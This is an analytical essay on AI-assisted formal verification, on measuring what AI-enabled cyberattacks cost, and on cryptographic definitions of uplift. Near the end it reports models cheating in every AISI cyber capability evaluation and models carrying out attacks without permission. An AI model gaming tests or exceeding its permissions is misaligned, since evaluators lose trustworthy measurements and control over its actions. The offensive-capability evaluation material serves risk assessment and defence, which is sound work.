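Defenders of formal methods have a good reply to all of these examples. Researchers can add an interface that a game omitted, as Paterson and Watson did for SSH, and they can prove that code is free of particular errors. The main obstacle has been the amount of work required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Galois, a formal verification company, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can automate the hardest part of this work. Developers could then prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to fix each new one.

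A project by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem supports this argument. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on vast numbers of inputs to find crashes. The project turned the existing tests, which check only the inputs somebody has tried, into theorems that cover every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

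For each of 239 test programs, Claude wrote a proof that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified the steps, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. No human team could plausibly have written that much by hand in the time.

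Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. According to OpenNET, the project also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the format's published specification. This is stronger than proving that the code doesn't crash, since a program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers.

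The proofs still depend on a model of the computer. They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of how Linux behaves. Most servers and personal computers use other processors, and the proofs don't cover the same source code compiled for those. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family that is harder to model but much more common. Both projects analysed the compiled program, so their results don't depend on the compiler being correct.

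The choice of theorem matters as much as the model of the machine. A proof of memory safety could have prevented many of the bugs found in cryptographic libraries, if it covered the affected code. It would not have prevented the 2009 attack on SSH, because OpenSSH behaved as its programmers intended, without crashing or misusing memory. Ruling out that attack would have required a theorem about what an outsider can learn from the server's responses, including its responses to incomplete packets. A proof that a program exits normally also doesn't limit what its processor's power consumption reveals or what its users tell a stranger.

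This is why Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that making proofs easier to produce has moved the bottleneck to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this, but people outside the industry have found the same problem. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but points out that verified systems can still have bugs. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions about the surrounding software, mistakes in specifications, and faults in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves.

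## How do evaluators measure what AI-enabled attacks cost?

Exploiting a bug, a careless employee or a false assumption in a specification takes skilled work, which security games don't count. Evaluators who test how well AI models carry out cyberattacks usually assume instead that the attacker has too few skilled people to attack every potential target.

### An attacker who is short of labour

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants money, has technical skill, and is "constrained primarily by human labor". This attacker can use the best AI models, either through a developer's service or on their own machines, and build them into automated systems that find vulnerabilities, exploit them and collect the proceeds. Zhuo and colleagues assume no state-level capabilities, no inside access to proprietary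 systems and no new way of breaking cryptography.

The profit-seeking attacker wants to make as much money as possible from a large population and doesn't mind failing against most of it. It can use any interface but has to pay for every hour of work. The polynomial-time adversary, by contrast, is limited to the interfaces that the game allows, but it can use any efficient attack through them, including one nobody has discovered.

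Zhuo and colleagues took this threat model from Carlini and colleagues, whose *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* includes a simple formula for an attacker's profit. lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, gives it as

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit).

Suppose a little-known program has 1,000 users and an attacker can make $10 from each. The attacker loses $40,000 if the exploit takes $50,000 of expert labour, but makes $9,500 if an AI agent can produce it for $500. The number of victims needed to break even falls from 5,000 to 50, so software that was once too obscure to attack becomes a profitable target. Carlini and colleagues also expect cheap labour to raise the profit from each victim, because a model can read stolen files and adjust the ransom to what it finds.

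Real cases partly support this picture. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to run a data extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI agent for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. States apparently also want to save labour, so a model that excludes them misses some of the demand for AI-enabled attacks.

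Excluding new cryptographic breaks was more reasonable in February 2026 than it is now. Anthropic's search for the HAWK attack cost about $100,000 and took little specialist labour, so an attacker with money but few experts could pay for a similar search. Such a search might find nothing, but the attacker Zhuo and colleagues describe already accepts that most attempts will fail.

Other evaluators consider several kinds of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, for attackers ranging from novices to the most capable organised groups. The same model might help a novice a great deal and an expert very little, so an estimate of uplift has to specify the attacker.

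### Which capabilities do developers treat as dangerous?

Several AI developers have published thresholds for dangerous cyber capability, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds in force in January 2026.

| Developer and framework | What the model must be able to do | Number attached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, "High" level | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None |
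| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Give enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Magic, version 1.0 | Make it cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure | At least 10 times cheaper |
| Meta, one of three cyber thresholds | Find and exploit flaws in popular, well-protected software, quickly or for much less than black-market prices | Flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find |

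In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set one cyber threshold at a reduction of at least tenfold in the overall cost of an attack. Version 3.0 replaced this number in September 2025 with the wording about expected harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical threshold.

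OpenAI also removed a numerical threshold from its framework. In an early version, it suggested treating a model as high-risk if the model more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. Jackson and colleagues could not find out why OpenAI removed the threshold.

They criticise the remaining thresholds for relying on undefined words such as "significantly". They also object that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of with attackers who have no AI. For example, if each new model made attacks three times cheaper than the last one did, no single release would reach a tenfold threshold, but attacks would be 27 times cheaper after three releases.

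Measuring expected harm has an advantage over measuring cost, because a tenfold reduction in the cost of a rare and harmless attack matters less than a twofold reduction in the cost of ransomware. But a threshold based on expected harm requires an estimate of how many people will attack and how much damage they will do, and that estimate is harder to test than a price.

### Which steps cost the most?

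An attack usually has several stages, and AI may help with only some of them. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of expert work: 10 to research the target, 50 to find a flaw and build an exploit, 30 to move through the network, and 10 to steal the data. If AI does all the research, the attack still takes 90 hours. If AI instead makes finding the flaw and building the exploit ten times faster, the total falls to 55 hours. To make the whole attack ten times faster, AI would have to help with stages that take up at least 90 of the original 100 hours.

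Google DeepMind (2025) published a framework for finding where AI could greatly reduce the time, money or expertise that cyberattacks require. Its researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued, and grouped them into seven typical attack chains. They looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that require a lot of these resources. They then wrote 50 challenges covering different stages to test whether a model relieved those bottlenecks.

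Defenders can use the results to decide where to concentrate their effort, which they can't do with an average score over unrelated puzzles. But records of past attempts show how people used the models available at the time, and a stage that nobody tried to automate in 2024 may be easy for an agent in late 2026. Attackers can also change the chain, for example by buying stolen passwords instead of looking for a flaw.

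### The price of one success

Evaluators measure the effort an attack takes in several ways. Success rates measure how often an attempt works. Tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, measure how much work the model did, and evaluators can convert them into money using the developer's price list. Expert hours measure how long a human expert would need for the same task. Elapsed time matters most when a defender is about to fix the flaw.

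A low success rate can hide a cheap attack. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that tests AI models' cyber capabilities, proposes reporting

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs,

which equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its tests of a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
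|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

An attacker who can keep trying would probably consider both challenges solved. The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker pays more. If the attempts are independent, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 175 runs (roughly $670) for the first challenge and 71 runs (roughly $2,850) for the second.

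The estimates are also uncertain. Irregular reports success rates without the number of runs, and the 4.16% rate could come from one success in 24. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

For challenges that a model never solves, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, because failure after spending $10,000 is stronger evidence that a challenge is hard for the model than failure after spending $2. By a standard statistical rule, if all n independent attempts fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. This bound applies only to the model and setup that the evaluator tested.

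Cost per success works best as a measure for attackers who have many targets and little to lose from failing. A spy who attacks one government network may get only one attempt before the defenders notice, so the probability of success on that attempt matters more than the average cost. In many security games, the adversary can make a large number of queries at no risk. Using cost per success relies on a similar assumption, that the attacker can make many attempts and risks little by failing.

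### How the token budget changes the result

When evaluators choose to stop a run can determine whether the model appears capable of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

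Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, these long runs cost an average of about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The largest budget therefore gives each run the best chance of success, but doesn't always use the fewest tokens per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, each success would take on average 40 million tokens with the small budget and about 167 million with the large one. An attacker who can retry freely would prefer many short runs, while one who gets a single attempt would use the larger budget.

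AISI and Irregular found that, on sets of hard tasks, the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. Retrying short runs doesn't help if the task can't be finished in a run that short.

### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

Most cyber evaluations are separate puzzles that each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker has to link many steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

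AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with more tokens.

A newer version of Mythos Preview did better a month later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences, since a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times or six.

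Both ranges are easier to attack than most companies' networks. The attacker starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. The results are good evidence that models can take over small, poorly defended networks by themselves, but weak evidence about well-defended ones. In April, AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

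AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model completes with 80% reliability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

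The token budget also has a large effect on measured capability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. Tasks that take humans longer generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that nobody could use these models to complete the attack.

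The human completion times used for comparison are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its separate tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Few of these have human timings, and the newest models solved nearly all of them. A time horizon of 14 hours is also longer than the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours.

### Attacks that pay for themselves

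The cost of an attack is more informative when we can compare it with what the attacker would earn. This comparison is unusually easy for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. An evaluator can copy the blockchain, attack the copy and count the money taken.

In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested agents on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them in simulated attacks worth about $550 million, but the models might have seen many of the original attacks in their training data. On contracts first exploited after March 2025, the agents' attacks were worth up to $4.6 million.

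The researchers then ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average cost per contract examined | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| New exploitable flaws found | 2 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 |
| Revenue minus model fees | $218 |

A success rate of 0.07% was therefore enough to cover the model's fees. The profit was small and came from only two flaws, so a repeat of the experiment could easily have lost money. The profit figure doesn't account for the researchers' labour or any computing costs apart from the model. Halving the model's fees would have raised the profit to about $1,950, nine times the actual figure.

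Simulated revenue from smart contracts may be a poor guide to other crimes. An attacker who exploits a smart contract can receive the money immediately, but a ransomware group must persuade its victim to pay, and someone who steals documents must find a use or a buyer for them. Carlini and colleagues' formula combines these problems into a single figure for profit, which evaluators can rarely measure outside a blockchain.

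### People with and without AI

These tests don't directly measure uplift, because none compares the same people with and without a model. The study of phishing emails by Heiding and colleagues came closer by measuring the labour each email took. *CyberSecEval 3*, a 2024 evaluation by researchers at Meta, included an early controlled study of hacking.

In one study, 62 Meta employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without, first attempted a hacking challenge with internet access but no AI model. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. The model did not significantly improve either group's completion rate.

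Everyone worked without AI first, so practice could have improved the second result, and tiredness could have worsened it. Assigning the order at random would have separated those effects from the effect of the model. The finding is also far out of date, because Llama 3 advised a person who did the work, whereas the agents of 2026 can do most of the work themselves.

More recent evidence suggests that the remaining human labour can still cost more than the tokens. In July 2026 AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. The models found an attack for less than £150 in tokens, and all of them reported problems worth fixing. That figure leaves out the time staff spent sorting through the reports. As with claimed attacks on ciphers, this work falls mainly on defenders. The test was also more realistic than one on an undefended range, because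 it used a copy of a real system with the same detection tools and defences.

### Combining the steps into a risk estimate

A range measures a whole attack on one simulated network. To estimate the risk to thousands of real networks, some researchers estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If an attack needs steps 1 to n, then

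P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | all earlier steps).

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which AI doubles the chance of getting into a network and changes nothing else.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reach valuable machines | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Avoid being stopped | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Get the victim to pay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
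| Whole attack | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Doubling the probability of one step doubles the probability of the whole attack, so the attacker now needs an average of 25 attempts per success instead of 50. The more likely a step already was to succeed, the less the attacker can gain by improving it. Perfecting the first step would make the attack five times as likely to succeed, but perfecting a step that already worked 90% of the time would make it only 11% more likely.

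The conditional probabilities in the formula matter because some targets are weak at every step. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all companies are careless and half are careful. Each step works 90% of the time against a careless company and 10% of the time against a careful one. Each step then succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The attack actually succeeds 41% of the time, because an attacker who passes the first step is probably facing a careless company.

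Jackson and colleagues recommend a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones affect others. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. Suppose the 0.40 chance of getting in applies only if a model can write attack messages at expert level, and we think there is a 25% chance that it can. The chance of getting in is then

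0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.25,

and the whole attack succeeds 2.5% of the time. If a new test raises our confidence in the model's ability to 75%, the chance of getting in rises to 0.35 and the total to 3.5%. The network can also work backwards, using evidence of successful attacks to revise the estimate of what attackers' models can do.

To turn probability into harm, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

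expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success.

In the example above, the model makes each attempt twice as likely to succeed. If AI also raises the number of attackers by half and doubles how often each one tries, expected harm rises sixfold (1.5 × 2 × 2) rather than twofold.

Most of these inputs are expert judgements. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts what a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks implied for each factor in one ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five expert roles and produce the estimates. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI.

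In the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of step probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other more about quantities than about probabilities. Tests of AI models provide evidence mainly about the steps, so better tests alone may not settle the largest disagreements.

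Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Neither benchmark covers social engineering, and no step can partly succeed. Jackson and colleagues add that cybersecurity companies, which supply much of the available data, may exaggerate threats that their products address. There is also no record of past catastrophes to check the predictions against. The models are still useful for showing where two people disagree. For example, one may expect more attackers, while the other expects each attack to work more often.

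### How long does a cost estimate last?

A price in dollars goes out of date even if the model stays the same. Irregular suggests also reporting token counts and repeating tests periodically, since an attack that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Token counts go out of date too, because newer models can solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

The newest range results described here are for models from the first half of 2026, so they probably understate what the strongest models can do in December. AISI's later publications on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in September and October, were mainly about attacks the models carried out without permission, and they don't give a comparable cost per success.

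Access to these capabilities is also spreading. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An attacker who runs an open model avoids the developer's monitoring and pays only for computing.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that human benchmarks, which compare models with people, help predict performance on new tasks, but that many lose their value once models become very good. If a model solves every task in a set, the results no longer show whether its successor is better, but they can still show whether it is cheaper.

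Success rates can also be wrong because the model cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a fault in the test, its cost per success may understate what it would cost to attack a real target.

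## Can AI uplift be defined as a security game?

Evaluators can estimate what an attack by one model costs, but uplift compares an attacker who has the model with the same attacker without it. A cryptographic-style definition of uplift would have to specify both attackers' resources, the targets they face and what counts as success. Cryptographers have published several ideas that might serve as parts of such a definition, although they designed most of them for other purposes.

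### One number for time and luck

Some attacks are slow and certain, while others are fast and rarely work. A security level in bits has to rank both on one scale. When the attacker must find something, such as a key or a forged signature, cryptographers usually divide the attack's running time T by its success probability ε and take the lowest value over all attacks:

security level = log₂(T/ε).

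An attack that takes 2^40 steps and finds the key once in 2^20 tries therefore counts as 2^60 steps. Evaluators report the same measure in dollars, as the expected cost per success.

Games in which the attacker guesses a coin toss are harder to score, because a blind guess is right half the time. One natural measure of success is δ, the attacker's chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, but dividing T by δ gives absurd results. Every generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a longer, random-looking string has a very fast test with a δ of about 2^−64, though the test may need advice, and T doesn't include the time to find it. By this formula, the generator would have little more than 64 bits of security even if nobody could find the seed without trying all 2^128 possibilities.

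Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, resolved this by squaring δ and letting the adversary answer "don't know". The cost of an attack becomes

T/(αδ²),

where α is how often the adversary gives an answer, and δ counts only those answers. Suppose an attack takes 2^40 steps and learns the coin toss for certain once in 2^20 runs, but learns nothing the rest of the time. If the adversary guesses blindly in the other runs, α is 1 and δ is 2^−20, so the cost is 2^80. If it admits ignorance instead, α is 2^−20 and δ is 1, and the cost falls to 2^60.

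The square reflects how many runs an attacker needs to become confident. *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability* (Watanabe and Yasunaga, 2021) defines security as the total computation needed to win with a probability such as 99%. An outer adversary runs an ordinary one repeatedly and combines its answers. If the ordinary adversary is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over about 130 runs is right 99% of the time. If it is right only 50.1% of the time, the vote needs about 1.35 million runs. The edge over blind guessing is 100 times smaller, so the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many runs. *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) proves that the 2018 and 2021 definitions are equivalent for coin-guessing games.

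These definitions can cover part of an AI-enabled attack. Watanabe and Yasunaga allow any measure of cost, as long as repeating a task ℓ times costs ℓ times as much. Model fees meet this condition.

Cryptographic security definitions count only the computation needed to run an attack. They leave out the work of finding the attack, because that work doesn't have to be repeated for a second key. Skilled labour is often similar, because an expert who builds a tool for one break-in can reuse it in others.

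They also assume that attempts are independent. When the adversary has to find a secret, Watanabe and Yasunaga give it a new secret on each attempt and count a single success as a win. Like cost per success, this approach fits an attacker with many targets better than a spy with one.

### A baseline attacker

Neither definition compares an attacker with a less well-equipped one. Lee's *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024) comes closer. Lee gives every game a dummy adversary, which can only guess because its messages don't depend on anything it receives from the challenger. Bit security is then the cost of convincing an observer, who sees only wins and losses, that the real adversary does better than the dummy.

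Lee developed this definition partly because the earlier ones seemed unsatisfactory. Micciancio and Walter's definition relies on a hypothetical quantity with no intuitive meaning, and Watanabe and Yasunaga's treats guessing a coin flip and finding a secret as separate cases. Lee showed that either definition can assign two different security levels to what is essentially the same game.

One could replace the dummy with a person who has no AI model. Lee doesn't propose this, but the statistical result behind the definition holds for any two success rates. In the invented example from the discussion of risk estimates, an attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 4% with it. An observer needs between 660 and 2,200 attempts to tell with 99% reliability whether the attacker has AI. Telling a 2% success rate from zero takes only about 120 to 390 attempts. Meta's 2024 study of hacking with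 Llama 3 had 62 participants, far too few to detect a difference between 2% and 4%.

Even with enough attempts, this method would measure the effort needed to show that uplift exists instead of the amount an attacker saves. That effort falls as uplift grows. Replacing the dummy with people who don't have AI also makes the comparison success rate depend on whom the evaluator recruits, whereas the rules of the game determine how well a dummy can do.

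### Could the attacker have done it anyway?

By a more general test from cryptography, someone gains nothing from an interaction if they could have produced its result without taking part. Semantic security applies this test by comparing what an adversary can compute with and without the ciphertext.

Suppose someone claims they can tell two brands of cola apart. A tester secretly tosses a coin to choose a brand, pours a glass and asks which it is. After 20 correct answers, the tester is convinced. But if the claim is true, the tester could have written a perfect record of the session in advance by tossing a coin 20 times and copying each result into the answer column. The tester therefore learned nothing from the session except that the claim is true.

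In a proof, a simulator plays the role of the tester with the coin. It is an efficient algorithm that takes no part in the real interaction but produces a record that no efficient observer can distinguish from a real one. An attacker could therefore do anything with the simulated record that they could do with the real one.

The same comparison seems well suited to AI models. A model would add nothing if an attacker without it could have achieved the same result. Taken literally, however, the standard definition implies that no existing model adds anything, because the simulator may take any polynomial amount of time. A model that reduces a million hours of work to one hour may therefore count as adding nothing. In 2006 Silvio Micali and Rafael Pass proposed a stricter version, in which the simulator must take about as long as the party it imitates, so the saved hours would count.

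Even then, a second difficulty is that the simulator could run the trained model itself, because a simulator can be any efficient program and a program can contain the model's fixed file of numbers. To rule this out, a definition would have to list the tools the attacker has without the new model, such as search engines, published exploits or last year's models. The measured uplift would then depend on the list. Developers already face this problem in their safety frameworks when they choose what to compare a new model with.

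### Attackers with a budget

Simulation also underlies a framework in which the attacker weighs costs against rewards. In *Rational Protocol Design* (2013), Garay, Katz and colleagues noted that traditional definitions are often criticised for ignoring attackers' incentives, which may lead to protocols that defend against very unlikely attacks. They modelled security as a game between a designer and an outside attacker. The designer chooses a protocol, and the attacker sees it and then chooses a polynomial-time strategy, which may include taking over some of the participants.

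The difficult part is deciding what the attacker has gained, since leaked information can take many forms. Garay and colleagues solve this in three steps:

1. They describe an ideal service that does the protocol's job perfectly, then add explicit commands for breaking it, such as one that reveals a participant's input.
2. They assign a value to each command, and a price to taking over each participant.
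3. They look for a simulator that can reproduce the effects of the real attack using the ideal service. The attacker earns credit only for the commands that the simulator can't avoid using.

A protocol is secure for a given set of values if no strategy earns the attacker a positive payoff. For example, suppose three servers each hold part of a secret that is worth $10,000 to an attacker, and any two parts reveal it. If taking over each server costs $6,000, the attacker would spend $12,000 to steal the secret and lose $2,000, so a rational attacker wouldn't try. The same system would be insecure under a traditional definition that lets the adversary take over two servers.

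If an AI agent reduces the price of taking over a server to $3,000, the theft makes a profit of $4,000. Requiring all three parts would cut the profit to $1,000, which weakens the incentive to attack but doesn't remove it. The framework can therefore rank two insecure designs, which most security definitions can't do. Most of its results require only rough limits on the attacker's values, not exact figures. Badertscher, Garay and colleagues later applied the framework to Bitcoin in *But Why Does It Work?* Earlier proofs for Bitcoin had assumed that honest participants control most of the computing power.

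In the server example, uplift is the fall in price from $6,000 to $3,000. The framework shows what follows from that fall, but the fall itself has to be measured separately. The framework also leaves out the work of finding an attack. The chosen strategy must run in polynomial time, but Garay and colleagues give the attacker unlimited computing power to choose it, so the attacker always finds the best one.

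The game is also zero-sum, so the designer loses exactly what the attacker gains. Ransomware attacks aren't zero-sum, because a hospital can lose far more from cancelled operations than the criminals collect. Garay and colleagues left games with unequal gains and losses to later work.

### A security game for AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, March 2026) defines a security game that includes an AI system. The definition covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. It relies on a rule φ, which takes a prompt, its context (such as a retrieved document) and the system's result, and accepts the result if it is correct, useful and harmless.

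The full game runs as follows:

1. The challenger trains the model in several rounds. Depending on the powers it has in this version of the game, the adversary may alter the training data or see the model between rounds.
2. The adversary may then study the finished model, by inspecting it, querying it or both.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and, if the rules allow, a context.
4. The model produces a result.
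5. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result, unless a second rule marks the win as trivial. An adversary that trained the model to believe elephants can fly, for example, gets no credit for asking it whether they can.

Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Villa and colleagues call a system p-complete if φ accepts its results with probability at least p in the absence of an attack, and they subtract the remaining failures:

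Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

If p is 95% and an adversary obtains unacceptable results 40% of the time, its advantage is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The system is secure to within ε if no polynomial-time adversary has an advantage above ε.

The definition has practical uses for designers. Villa and colleagues sketch a proof that a model that proposes answers and another that filters them are secure together if each is secure for its own part of φ. They also argue that one standard definition of privacy for training data conflicts with usefulness, because a classifier that reveals nothing about any individual training picture can't learn to tell cats from dogs.

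But the game defines the security of an AI system, while uplift concerns the security of other systems. The two overlap when someone tricks a model into writing an exploit against its developer's wishes. φ would reject that result, so the adversary would win, but the win would count the same whether or not the exploit worked and however much labour it saved.

Villa and colleagues define φ relative to the designer's objectives. If criminals built a model to write exploits and chose a φ that accepts exploits, the model could be perfectly secure under this definition while giving its owners a great deal of uplift.

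Villa and colleagues state that φ can't be implemented, so nobody can run the game in full generality either. No program can decide in every case what is correct, useful and harmless. An evaluator can still test a narrower rule, such as whether the output contains a particular password.

### Two adversaries in one analysis

The September 2026 paper on bounded participation by Maleki and colleagues deals with automation more directly by using two adversaries. In their system, every account on a website must answer a new challenge before a deadline in each period. They want to know how much it costs to keep many fake accounts active.

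A polynomial-time adversary attacks the cryptography. It tries to forge another account's response or to work out a challenge before the period begins, and Maleki and colleagues show that it fails, using standard assumptions about hash functions and digital signatures. For the cost analysis, they switch to an adversary with unlimited computing power, which may also hire workers, forward challenges to other people and use AI. The only restriction is that each channel, for example a browser session or a device, can answer at most τ challenges before the deadline. Keeping s accounts active for T periods then requires at least

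sT/τ

channel-periods, where one channel-period is the use of one channel for one period. With 1,000 accounts and τ = 3, the attacker needs 334 channels in each period, or about 10,000 channel-periods over 30 periods.

The theorem gives a number of channels, so Maleki and colleagues get a cost in dollars by adding the assumption that every channel-period costs at least some fixed amount. They warn that bulk discounts could make this assumption false. The minimum cost can also be low. For example, at one cent per channel-period, maintaining 1,000 fake accounts for 30 periods would cost only about $100.

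This analysis treats AI as a measurable change in speed or price, which does not affect the cryptographic proof. If models answer ten times faster, τ rises by about a factor of ten and the minimum number of channels falls by the same factor, but the cost still grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The analysis still applies when the adversary gets a better tool, so it is much more useful than a theorem that does not.

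The method works because the website requires every account to use up a resource that the website can count. A company can't impose that requirement on each step an intruder takes through its network, and the intruder can choose whichever route takes the fewest resources.

### Which targets, and whose skills?

A security game specifies how the challenger draws its secret, which makes a success probability meaningful, but evaluators of cyberattacks have no agreed distribution of targets. Suppose an AI model raises an attacker's success rate against weakly defended companies from 2% to 20%, but leaves it at 1% against well-defended ones. The same model then makes the attacker 9.5 times as successful overall if 90% of the targets are weakly defended, but only 2.6 times as successful if 10% are.

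Evaluators can reply that the distribution of targets doesn't have to be universal. They can publish a fixed set of targets and report results for it, or report separately on small businesses, hospitals and banks. Password researchers did something similar when they replaced the assumption that users choose passwords uniformly at random with curves fitted to real leaks. But attackers choose their targets, and AI changes which ones are worth attacking, so the evaluators' distribution may not match the targets they attack.

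Cryptography also has reductions, which let conclusions about one problem apply to another. One example comes from the quadratic residuosity problem behind Goldwasser and Micali's encryption, which is to decide whether a number x is a square modulo n. If x is a difficult case, it can be multiplied by a random square. The product is a square exactly when x is, but in other respects it looks like a random case. An algorithm that does well on random cases can therefore solve every case for that n, with some repetition.

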